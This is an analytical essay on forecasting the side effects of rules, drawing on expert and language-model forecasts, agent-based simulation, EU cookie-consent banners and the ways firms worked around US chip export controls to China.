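| 14 trials by the nudge units | 237 behavioural scientists | 4.98 percentage points | 1.61 percentage points |

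The practitioners overestimated the effects of all 53 exercise programmes, and the average effect by a factor of 15. In all three experiments, a prediction of no effect would have been more accurate. Experience helped somewhat, but even scientists who had run more than five nudge trials overestimated the nudge units' results by 2.2 points on average.

Bowen notes that these were probably difficult cases, since researchers prefer to test ideas whose results are not obvious. The forecasts suggest that rule makers should be skeptical that a rule will work as they hope. But they covered only intended effects, so they don't show whether the same experts would notice a rule's side effects.

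Language models can predict the results of economics studies better than a forecast of zero effect. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of studies and asked them to predict the results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers released after its training data ended. Its mean squared error was about half that of always predicting zero, and about 40% lower than that of predicting the average effect in the other papers. Nearly all the studies were randomised trials. Of the 39 papers Vivalt considered, two concerned actual rules, one on phones in schools and the other on buying sugary drinks with food benefits.

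### Agent-based models and the Lucas critique

An agent-based model makes explicit how an effect comes about, which forecasters who give only a probability do not have to do. A programmer creates many agents, gives each one characteristics and ways of behaving, and lets them affect one another step by step. In the epidemic simulation above, the agents are 5,000 simulated people who infect each other.

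For the yearly safety report, the agents would be 10,000 firms with different earnings and numbers of users. In each simulated year, every firm decides whether to report, withdraw its product or split it between two companies. The users of a withdrawn product move to a competitor. If that takes the competitor past 50,000 users, it has to make the same choice a year later. A spreadsheet that multiplies the cost of a report by the number of firms would leave out this chain of events.

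The hard part is deciding how the agents behave. Programmers usually want to use past data, but in 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why it can mislead. People's behaviour depends partly on the policies they live under and expect, so a pattern measured under one policy may disappear under another. Lucas was criticising the large economic models of the time. In their data, higher inflation went with lower unemployment, which suggested that a government could accept some inflation in return for more jobs. But once workers and firms expected the inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and most of the extra jobs disappeared.

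The Lucas critique applies to thresholds. Suppose that, before the reporting duty, 300 firms a year grew past 50,000 users. An analyst who projected that rate forward would predict 300 new reports a year. But those firms had no reason to stay small. Once growth brings a new duty, some will stop at 49,000 users, and the old data cannot show how many.

A modeller can partly avoid this by giving the agents goals, such as profit, and letting them choose again under each new rule. But the agents can choose only from the options in the model. If the modeller has not thought of splitting a product, no simulated firm will split one, so a red team's list of possible moves is a useful starting point. A good check would be to simulate an older rule that the modeller did not use to build the model and compare the result with what firms did.

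Some researchers now use language models as the agents. *Position* (2026), a paper about predicting AI's effects on jobs, describes a simulation of 8.4 million New Yorkers whose overall behaviour researchers checked against census and labour statistics. It argues that such agents could be placed in hypothetical futures, for which no historical data exist. This would avoid the Lucas critique if the agents reacted to new conditions as people do. Matching today's statistics is weak evidence that they do, because a model can reproduce how many people work now and still be wrong about how many would stop if the rules changed. Another paper makes a similar objection in its title, *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026).

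In *Artificial Institutions* (2026), simulated traders with the same values and costs behaved differently when the rules of exchange changed. This doesn't establish whether real traders would have changed their behavior in the same way.

### Language models in place of survey respondents

Language models are easier to check against people when both answer the same questions. For the 2024 paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 play the participants in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions of 476 effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and were at least as good as human forecasters' predictions.

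The 2026 journal version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, confirms the strong correlation but adds that the model systematically overestimated the size of effects. A correlation can be perfect even if every prediction is twice the true size. A strong correlation is therefore good enough for choosing the best of five warning labels, but not for estimating whether a label's benefits exceed its costs. Correlations were lower for 15 megastudies, though again similar to those for experts' predictions.

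*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how many randomly chosen people an opinion poll needs to be as accurate, on average, as a model's estimates of public opinion. On 961 questions from older surveys, 16 models matched polls of between 6 and 23 people. Even a poll of 23 people typically has an error of about ten percentage points when opinion is split 60 to 40. On questions from newer surveys, mostly from the United States and Western Europe, the models matched polls of 7 to 49 people.

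Combining the models hardly helped, because they made much the same mistakes. All 16 together were worth 25 respondents on the older surveys, compared with 23 for the best one alone. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. If a ministry asked several models about a draft rule and they all gave the same answer, the agreement would be little reassurance. Giving the best model real survey results helped far more. For subgroups such as one party's voters, it was worth 27 respondents by itself but 163 once it had the survey's overall result.

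Simulating specific individuals is harder still. In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) reports on a study in which "digital twins", models built to imitate particular people, failed to reproduce those people's views.

The closest test involving firms had somewhat better results. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) asked a model to answer as the chief financial officer of a particular company on a particular date, rating their optimism about the American economy. They compared 6,075 of its answers with those the real officers had given. The model matched the officers reasonably well, but its answers had only about 75% of the real spread. That figure was 90% for officers whose earlier answers the model could see and 26% for those new to the survey.

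Too little variation among simulated firms is a serious flaw in a search for side effects, because side effects often come from unusual firms. In the invented example, only 6% of firms withdrew their product. If every simulated firm resembled the typical one, none would withdraw. With a new kind of rule, there are also no earlier answers to give the model.

Graham and colleagues tested stated opinions, which are very different from decisions about a law. It is hard to find a study that asked experts or models how firms would respond to a specific law and then checked what the firms did, though one may exist. Official cost estimates come closest, since they depend partly on how many firms comply. Researchers could also check individual past forecasts, such as the chip industry's 2020 forecast about restrictions on sales to China. Until someone does this systematically, the good results from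 surveys and trials are only indirect evidence about firms, which have lawyers, competitors and money at stake.

### Forecasts about AI itself

Rules on AI also depend on a forecast of how the technology will develop. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Most of the predictions were too low, including several from "superforecasters", people with the best records of predicting world events.

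| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
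| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Leaders of AI companies came closer but were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Forecasters did well on the wider economy. Most expected AI to have no large effect on growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. A rule aimed at what AI models can do would therefore have rested on worse forecasts than a rule aimed at jobs.

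These four misses are correlated. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue, and many of his forecasts assumed something in between. The faster progress continued, so forecasts on several subjects failed together. The misses are therefore weaker evidence of a permanent bias than four independent misses would be, and raising every new forecast could produce the opposite error. Todd's own estimate of AI revenue for the end of 2026, $225 billion, may be too high.

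Errors of this size can make a rule start at the wrong time. Suppose legislators in 2025 wanted a safety duty to begin before AI could reliably complete three-hour tasks. Based on the usual forecast, a start date of October 1, 2026, would have seemed to be three months before AI reached that level, but it would have been about six months after.

Forecasters can reduce this problem by making separate forecasts for fast and slow AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) gives weekly estimates from several AI models of how catastrophic risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Applying the same approach to a proposed safety duty would take four forecasts, with and without the duty at each speed. Legislators could then see whether the case for the duty depends on assumptions about the pace of AI, which have recently been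 wrong.

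## Could the spread of cookie consent banners have been foreseen?

The cookie banner is probably the best-known side effect of any technology rule, and it is old enough that the methods described so far can be tested against documents from the time. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies keep items in a shopping cart or keep a user logged in, while others let advertising companies track a person across sites.

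Cookie consent banners come from the EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 and from the way regulators interpreted a 2009 amendment to it. Many people blame them on a later EU privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018 and made banners stricter and more common. Utz, Degeling and colleagues report in *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) that 46% of popular websites in Europe already showed a cookie notice in January 2018, and that the figure rose to 62% after the GDPR took effect.

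### From a right to refuse to a duty to ask

In November 2001 the European Parliament voted to forbid websites from placing cookies on a computer without the user's permission. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, which represents online marketers, vowed to get the proposal dropped, according to The Register's *EU wages war on cookie monster*. *Ban Cookie Banners* (Klonick, 2025) recounts that the industry's lobbyists pointed out that online shopping depended on cookies, and European governments were eager for online shopping to grow. The final 2002 directive required websites only to explain their cookies and offer "the right to refuse" them. Websites could usually comply with a paragraph in their privacy policy.

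In 2009 legislators rewrote the clause so that a website could store or read information on a device only if the user "has given his or her consent", except where a service strictly needed the cookie. The preamble treated browser settings as a way of consenting, and according to a statement in the Council's papers, the clause was "not intended to alter the existing requirement". On that reading, anyone whose browser accepted cookies had already agreed, and websites did not have to do anything new, even though the new wording looks like a switch from opt-out to opt-in.

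The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection regulators, disagreed. In a 2010 opinion on targeted advertising, it interpreted the clause as requiring clear notice and effective consent, and in 2011 it added that consent had to be obtained in advance. These opinions were not binding, and each country applied the directive through its own laws, which differed. The Netherlands pressed for strict opt-in, while the UK accepted implied consent. Klonick explains that advertising companies wanted one solution for every country, so they settled on a prominent notice and treated visitors who stayed on the site as having agreed.

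The GDPR changed the meaning of the consent that the ePrivacy Directive requires for cookies, although it does not regulate cookies specifically. Consent now requires "a clear affirmative act", and silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide revenue. Websites therefore replaced their notices with consent buttons. Many companies found it cheaper to show the same buttons everywhere than to build a separate system for Europe, so people outside Europe got banners too.

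Anyone assessing the text in 2009 therefore had to predict what regulators and later legislators would do with the word "consent" and how websites would respond.

### What people expected in 2009

Publishers and advertisers welcomed the 2009 amendment, according to Silicon Republic, an Irish technology news site. Parliament had rejected its own earlier opt-in amendment, which would have disrupted browsing by requiring "repeated pop-up windows" or similar labels on every page. Kimon Zorbas of IAB Europe said that legislators had "kept the existing opt-out regime" and that businesses now had a solid legal basis for relying on browser settings.

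The industry correctly predicted that strict opt-in would produce pop-ups, but it mistakenly thought it had averted strict opt-in. Someone looking for successful warnings would find the prediction about pop-ups and could easily miss that the same people were telling their members not to worry.

Others in the industry were less confident. Research Live's *EU cookie rule passes, but ad impact still unclear* quotes Ian Twinn, of a British advertisers' association, as saying the EU "has agreed the words, but they have not agreed what they mean". The article set out both readings of the clause and raised the possibility that requirements could vary from country to country. Stephen Noller, an advertising executive who chaired IAB Europe's policy committee, also warned that governments might interpret the directive differently.

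A conditional forecast could have combined these views. Suppose an analyst in November 2009 saw a 40% chance that regulators would insist on prior consent. If they did, the analyst put the chance that most popular websites would end up with pop-ups at 90%, and if they did not, at 10%. The overall chance of widespread pop-ups would be 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 10% = 42%. These numbers are invented, but even a much lower result would have justified adding a sentence to the directive to settle whether browser settings counted as consent.

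The regulators seem to have expected fewer requests than people eventually got. In a 2010 opinion, they suggested that accepting an advertising network's cookie could also count as accepting later readings of that cookie on other websites. If networks had asked for consent in this way, people might have faced a few dozen requests, but instead they got separate requests from each website.

### What the official assessments covered

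No official assessment of the 2009 consent wording seems to exist. The European Commission published an impact assessment with its 2007 proposal for the directive, but the cookie clause in that proposal still offered a right to refuse. Parliament added the consent requirement at first reading in 2008, though Klonick attributes it to the Commission. EU institutions rarely assess parliamentary amendments.

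When legislators adopted the GDPR in 2016, websites had been showing cookie banners for several years. They wrote in its preamble that an electronic request for consent must be "not unnecessarily disruptive" to the service a person is using. In April 2018, a month before the GDPR took effect, the Working Party warned in its guidelines that frequent requests could cause "click fatigue" and become less effective. Both texts show that officials knew about the problem, but neither includes an estimate of how many requests people would see.

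The first official assessment to examine cookie banners closely came in 2017, after they had already spread, with a proposal to replace the ePrivacy Directive. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports that the 2017 assessment found people had no time to read long privacy statements and struggled to understand what they were agreeing to. The assessment put the average cost of compliance at about €900 per website. It also cited a survey which found that 60% of EU citizens had changed their browser's privacy settings, suggesting that many would use a central setting for cookies.

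The Commission therefore proposed letting people give or refuse consent through their browser. Legislators argued over the proposal for eight years, and the Commission dropped it in 2025. The 2017 assessment had identified a real problem and a plausible remedy, but by then a large industry had organised its business around banners.

### When researchers knew that people would click without reading

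By 2009 there was good evidence that people would not make considered choices on every website. In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Faith Cranor, of Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that reading the privacy policy of every website an American visited in a year would take more than 200 hours, based on nearly 1,500 different websites at about ten minutes each. They studied full policies rather than short notices, but an assessor could have used their count of websites to estimate the number of cookie requests.

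Research on default settings was even older. In 2002 the marketing researchers Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse reported an experiment in which they asked people whether they wanted to hear about further health surveys. The share who agreed was 48% when people had to opt in and 96% when they had to opt out. A company that wanted consent could infer that the design of the question would matter a great deal.

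The most direct early evidence was published in April 2010, a few months too late for the 2009 text. Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell showed different versions of a consent request to about 80,000 people who cared enough about privacy to install an online privacy tool. Even among these users, the more the request resembled a software licence agreement, the more likely people were to accept it. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of such agreements had trained people to click "accept". The regulators who interpreted the directive in 2010 and 2011 and those who drafted the GDPR could have used this result.

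In May 2011, the British privacy regulator in effect ran a small pilot by putting an opt-in box on its own website. The number of visits its software could record fell by about 90%, because few visitors ticked the box. Any website that relied on advertising could see that it would lose most of its data if it made an honest opt-in request.

Utz and colleagues later measured how much design mattered. They first examined a random sample of 1,000 notices from popular European websites, collected in August 2018. About 86% offered no choice beyond a confirmation button, if that, and 57% used tricks such as a highlighted "accept" button or pre-ticked boxes. They then ran three experiments on a German shopping website between November 2018 and March 2019, with 82,890 visitors:

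- *Position.* A notice in the bottom left corner got a response from 37% of visitors, compared with 3% for a bar at the top of the screen.
- *Choices and defaults.* Visitors saw one of nine notices, with anything from no choice at all to a separate tick box for each outside company. When the boxes started out empty, fewer than 0.1% of visitors allowed cookies for every purpose.
- *Wording.* More people responded to a notice that mentioned "cookies" than to one that mentioned "your data", but fewer of them allowed the cookies. A link to the privacy policy made no difference to the response rate.

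These results come from a single website where about 85% of visitors stayed less than ten seconds. The owner asked the researchers not to block access to the page, so they could not test the large notices in the middle of the screen that many sites now use.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined the notices that the five most popular suppliers of consent software had placed on 680 leading British websites. Only 11.8% met the minimum requirements the researchers set, based on their reading of European law. The researchers then gave 40 people a browser extension that showed them eight kinds of notice as they browsed. Removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while offering detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample is small, but the method is close to the trial across many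 websites suggested earlier, and the technology it required already existed in 2009.

For *Circumvention by design*, Soe, Nordberg and colleagues (2020) inspected 300 consent notices from news sites by hand. A later review of research, *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), reports that 297 of them had manipulative designs. That total depends on a broad definition, under which an unwanted highlight counts as well as a hidden "reject" button.

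### An hour a year for everyone

An assessor in 2009 could have estimated the time that banners would take with a few lines of arithmetic. The following figures are an illustration, not a historical estimate. Suppose the EU has 300 million internet users, each of whom sees three banners a day and spends three seconds on each:

300 million × 3 × 3 seconds × 365 days ≈ 270 million hours a year

Three banners a day would have been a reasonable guess, since McDonald and Cranor's count works out to about four new websites a day. The time spent on each banner is less certain. The total is about 90 million hours at one second per banner and about 910 million hours at ten seconds.

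For each person this comes to only 55 minutes a year, which may be why nobody in the legislature treated it as a serious burden. At €5 per hour of free time, the total is worth nearly €1.4 billion a year. The rule would still be worthwhile if the average user valued the extra control over their data at more than about €4.60 a year. Many people might value it that much, but someone who clicks without reading gets very little control. The assessor would therefore have had to estimate how many people would read the banners, and the evidence on that was already discouraging.

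The Commission eventually did a similar calculation in the 2025 working document. It assumed that 337.5 million users each saw 85 banners a month and spent 3.5 seconds on each, which came to 334 million hours a year. It took the number of website visits from a company's blog post, so its inputs were not much better than those available in 2009. The two totals agree partly by luck and partly because the calculation was always easy.

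### A bad rule or a badly enforced one?

Some experts think the rule itself was sound. *EU data processing consent reform must account for market incentives* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, notes that fewer than 15% of the top 10,000 European websites have a banner that fully complies with the GDPR. It attributes this to under-resourced regulators and, more fundamentally, to websites' commercial interest in getting people to agree. The law requires consent for tracking, so a site that does not track its visitors can often do without a banner. GitHub, a site for sharing computer code, stopped using non-essential cookies in 2020 and was able to remove its banner.

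Enforcement can change the design of a banner. In January 2022 the French regulator announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because refusing cookies on their sites took more effort than accepting them. Google introduced a "reject all" button in Europe a few months later.

Klonick, by contrast, wants to abolish banners. She argues that they have turned consent into a ritual, that advertisers have moved on to other ways of identifying people, and that a visible but ineffective rule makes it harder to pass a better one. The last claim is hard to test. Europe did spend eight years failing to replace the directive, but the industry lobbied against stricter rules before and after banners appeared.

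Better enforcement would have made banners less manipulative, but not rare. Even if every site had a clear "reject" button that took people only two seconds to press, the Commission's other assumptions would still imply 190 million hours a year spent on banners. Bruegel also accepts that fully compliant banners would tire people out. The rule's defenders are therefore persuasive about manipulation but much less so about the number of requests.

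Who deserves the blame for the banners hardly matters to a forecast. Websites' incentives and regulators' small budgets were both visible in 2009, and an assessment that assumed willing compliance and full enforcement would have been wrong however good the rule was.

### Trackers, apps and warnings that failed

The GDPR covers far more than cookies, and economists have found side effects in other markets. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology companies more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of such companies by 15% for EU visitors. They tended to keep the largest, above all Google and Facebook, so market concentration rose by 17%. In the researchers' analysis, consent banners do not seem to have driven this increase. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, although an effect on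 advertising companies persisted.

Economists had described this risk before legislators adopted the GDPR. In a 2015 paper, James Campbell, Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker argued that consent requirements can favour large firms with many services, because users are more willing to take the trouble to consent to one large firm than to several small ones. They correctly predicted that large firms would benefit, though apparently for a different reason.

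The effect on apps was larger. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave and then halved the number of new ones. Losing an app that nobody uses does little harm, but the fall in new apps is more worrying because developers cannot tell in advance which of their apps will become popular. The invented reporting duty drove out small products in a similar way.

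Several alarming predictions did not come true. In 2012 the London firm QuBit warned that the cookie rules could cost the British economy £10 billion. Just before enforcement began that May, the regulator accepted implied consent, which removed the immediate reason to expect such a loss. But the GDPR brought in strict opt-in in 2018, and no loss on that scale followed. Online advertising in Europe continued to grow. Websites may have avoided the predicted losses by designing banners that pushed people to agree, and those banners were another side effect of the rules.

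A 2013 study for the US Chamber of Commerce estimated that the GDPR could reduce the EU's GDP by 0.8 to 1.3% if it seriously disrupted cross-border data flows. The final law kept several ways to send data abroad, and no such disruption occurred, so the estimate was never tested. But readers who remembered the percentage without the condition were badly misled.

### Grading the effects

The grades below apply the definitions given at the start, using the evidence available when legislators adopted each rule.

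| Effect | Rule | Grade | Method that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-ups on most popular websites | 2009 directive | Foreseen, if regulators required opt-in | Red-teaming the word "consent", with a forecast for each reading |
| Different requirements in each country | 2009 directive | Foreseen | Asking national regulators to apply the draft to sample websites |
| People click without reading | 2009 directive | Foreseeable | A pilot that follows people across many websites |
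| Designs that push people to agree | 2009 directive | Foreseeable | Red-teaming in the role of a website owner |
| Banners outside Europe | GDPR | Foreseeable | An impact assessment that covers global companies' costs |
| A larger share for the biggest trackers | GDPR | Foreseen in general terms | An impact assessment with a study of competition |
| Fewer apps | GDPR | Foreseeable in direction, though not in size | An impact assessment in which the number of products can change |

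The first grade is generous, because the industry was describing the effects of an amendment it believed Parliament had rejected. The third would change to "foreseen" for the GDPR, because Böhme and Köpsell published their experiment six years before its adoption. The grade for banners outside Europe is based on a 2012 article in which the law professor Anu Bradford explained how companies come to apply EU rules worldwide.

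Of these developments, the GDPR has the strongest claim to having been unforeseeable in 2009. An analyst could have guessed then that regulators would want prior consent, but could hardly have guessed that a later law would back it with fines of 4% of worldwide revenue. The warnings named here can't show how often such warnings are wrong, because there are too few of them and they were easy to find because they became famous.

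### The attempt to undo the banner

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed reducing the number of banners as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. (The part on AI became law separately in July 2026.) Websites would no longer need consent for some low-risk purposes, such as compiling their own visitor statistics. Where they still needed it, visitors would be able to refuse with one click, and the site could not ask again for six months.

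The most ambitious part, Article 88b, would have required websites to obey a signal from the visitor's browser. People could then have stated their preferences once instead of on every site. Media companies would have been exempt so they could keep asking readers to accept the advertising that pays for journalism.

Digital rights groups opposed much of the package but liked the idea of browser-level consent. Nineteen of them defended it in an open letter in September 2026, according to Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies*. In a joint position published by the Polish employers' confederation Lewiatan (2026), business groups called it "technically outdated" and recommended deleting Article 88b. Publishers feared that browser makers would become gatekeepers, while the largest platforms could still obtain consent when people opened an account.

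Experience supports parts of both arguments. As Dachwitz (2026) recalls in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, browsers introduced a "Do Not Track" signal more than 15 years ago and the advertising industry ignored it. Germany later created a legal framework for consent management services but let websites ignore their signals, and the regulator has certified only one such service. Voluntary signals have therefore had little effect, which is a good reason to make them binding. But Bruegel warned in December 2025 that many browser makers also profit from personal data and could make the settings confusing. Manipulative design would then move from websites to browsers, where fewer companies would control it.

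*Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of articles on the German news site netzpolitik.org, points out that the Commission made this proposal without a full impact assessment. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, said such changes needed a comprehensive assessment. The German government wanted one too, though it was worried about the European economy rather than privacy.

The estimates in the working document that accompanied the proposal are not very careful. In the text, the Commission estimates that 200 million people would use the browser settings and save 198 million hours, which it values at €500 million a year. At its own rate of €10.05 an hour, those hours would be worth about €2 billion. In a table in the same document, the €500 million figure is based on only 50 million users. The Commission also based its hourly wage on labour costs, which are well above the after-tax pay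 that studies of leisure time normally use. Euronews (2026) described the estimated productivity savings of roughly €5 billion a year as "slightly inflated".

On October 21, 2026, the member governments agreed on their position in the Council and struck out Article 88b. *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from KIberblick, a German site about AI, reports that the cookie rule stays in the ePrivacy Directive, with six purposes that need no consent. These include security, a website's own anonymous statistics, and measuring advertisements that match the page rather than the visitor. Visitors must be able to refuse with one click, and a site must then wait four months before asking again for the same purpose. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany considered a three-month wait long enough.

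None of this is law yet. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), and Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. The Council's text would then give governments 24 months to write the changes into national law, so the changes are unlikely to apply everywhere before 2029.

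That leaves time for a red team to examine the draft. A website that must wait four months before asking again "for the same purpose" could rename the purpose and ask the next day. An advertising company could present its tracking as audience measurement, and the 27 national laws could again differ on whether that is allowed. The Commission predicted that half of private websites and 80% of public ones would stop relying on consent, but that prediction was for its own version of the text. A new forecast for the Council's version could give the share of popular websites that will still show a banner two years after the rules apply. It would be easy to check, since researchers counted the banners on more than 6,000 such sites in 2018.

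## Could the side effects of US chip export controls have been foreseen?

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips because China could use them to develop weapons, surveillance systems and the AI models that support both. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, released the first major rule on October 7, 2022, and has revised it many times since, often because companies had found legal ways around it. The rule's first side effect was a product that went on sale within about a month, much faster than cookie banners, which took about a decade to spread.

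### Two thresholds and a slower link

The 2022 rule required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip reached two thresholds at once. One was a computing power score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip performs per second by the length of each operation in bits. The other was a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second between the chip and other chips. Officials reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", so a chip that needed a licence was usually a lost sale.

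Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, performs up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 312 by the bit length of 16 gives 4,992, just over the limit, and the chip's links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia had to reduce only one of the two figures to fall outside the rule. In November 2022 it confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power but links of 400 gigabytes a second. It later sold them the H800, a version of its faster H100 with links cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second.

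Officials included link speed in the rule because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slower links should slow the training. But the effect can be small. Suppose the chips spend 80 hours of a 100-hour training run computing and 20 hours waiting for data. Cutting the link speed from 600 to 400 GB/s makes the waiting 1.5 times as long, so the run takes 80 + 20 × 1.5 = 110 hours. A company could make up for that with about 10% more chips, or write software that lets the chips compute while the data is on its way. The Chinese company DeepSeek wrote such software and trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

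The redesign was foreseeable, because a red team playing Nvidia would have asked which of the two numbers was easier to reduce. Nvidia probably worked out the redesign before the public saw the rule. The government had told the company in a letter of August 26, 2022 that the A100 and H100 needed licences, and Nvidia said in November that the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter. Nvidia had no reason to tell officials about the gap.

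Officials' later conduct suggests that they had not meant to leave the A800 uncontrolled, even though any threshold leaves some chips below it. They closed the gap a year later, and in December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said of any chip redesigned around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

### The 2023 formula and the H20

The replacement rule came out on October 17, 2023. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) conceded that its first measure of computing power was ambiguous, because the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation". It introduced a new measure, total processing performance (TPP):

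TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

The 2 is there because manufacturers count each multiplication and each addition as a separate operation. The A100 performs 156 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same as before. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence whatever its link speed. (In reply to one commenter, the bureau said it was keeping the link limit, but the new control text does not contain one.)

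A company could have responded by selling several small chips instead of a large one. The bureau therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 also needed a licence. Exporters of chips in a band below these limits could notify the bureau and wait up to 25 days to learn whether they needed a licence. That band began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

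| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.4 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |

The new rule covered the A800 and H800, so Nvidia designed the H20. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 1.3% below the threshold for the notification band, and its performance density is too low to meet the band's alternative criterion. Its links to other chips are faster than the A100's.

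The formula also left out memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a trained model. To produce each word or part of a word, the chip must read the whole model from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at eight bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An A100 can read that about 29 times a second and an H20 about 57 times. For a single user, the H20 could therefore produce text almost twice as fast as the A100, although its TPP is less than half as high.

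Engineers understood this bottleneck well by 2023, so the gap was foreseeable. The gap's importance was harder to foresee because developers began to get better answers by letting models reason at length only in late 2024, which made the chips that run models far more valuable.

In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or link speed. It reversed course that July. A January 2026 rule then allowed case-by-case review of H200-class chips, which are much more powerful than the H20. According to the Federal Register, total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the quantity shipped to American users, and buyers must screen for unauthorised remote users.

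### Advance notice and stockpiling

The public could not comment on the 2022 or 2023 rule before it was issued, because both were interim final rules, which take effect first and receive comments afterwards. According to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report from the Government Accountability Office, the bureau said it chose this route partly to prevent stockpiling. It told commenters that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key manufacturing equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

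There is good evidence that buyers stockpile when they have advance notice of export controls. In 2020 Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, stockpiled chips during a 120-day grace period. On June 30, 2023 the Dutch government announced that some of ASML's chip-making machines would need export licences from September. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of that year to 46% in the third. ASML attributed much of the rise to old orders that it could now fill, so stockpiling may explain only part of it.

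Even without official notice, buyers can respond to rumours. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that four Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s, because they feared new controls. The October 2023 rule had a 30-day delay for most provisions, but within a week the US government told Nvidia that the limits on its main data-centre chips applied immediately.

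Secrecy also caused problems. The bureau received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule, covering 78 topics, and some identified mistakes. For example, one entry had accidentally applied a national-security control to certain computer technology, so companies needed authorisation to send it to any country except Canada. The bureau corrected this a year later. According to GAO, some companies stopped exporting until they could work out what the rule meant, and others dropped customers they thought the bureau might disapprove of. Industry representatives told GAO that they had no chance to warn of unintended consequences before the rule was enforceable.

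Public consultation would probably not have exposed the gap in the rule that let Nvidia sell the A800 for about 11 months, because the companies best able to spot it stood to gain from keeping quiet. A 60-day comment period might have been worthwhile if it had exposed the gap, even though it would have given buyers about two months to stockpile chips. Officials did consult an advisory committee that includes industry representatives, and they had help from scientists at the Department of Energy. They could have asked some of those scientists to design the best chip the draft allowed, which would have taken a few days and given buyers no warning.

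### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip can rent one in a data centre abroad and use it over the internet. The bureau had long interpreted its rules as allowing this. In a 2009 advisory opinion, it said that providing computing capacity was a service and did not count as exporting the computer.

Public warnings about the gap from before October 2022 are hard to find, though anyone who knew the 2009 opinion could have written one. Warnings came soon afterwards. In March 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese AI companies were already renting restricted chips. In May, researchers at two Washington think tanks set out ways to control cloud access, and in July a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced a bill on the subject. The bureau asked for comments on the problem in its October 2023 rule but left the gap open.

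Several attempts to close the remote-access loophole failed. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models, but it had not finished the rule when President Biden left office a year later. In September 2024 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The Senate did not take it up before the session ended, and the House passed a new version in January 2026.

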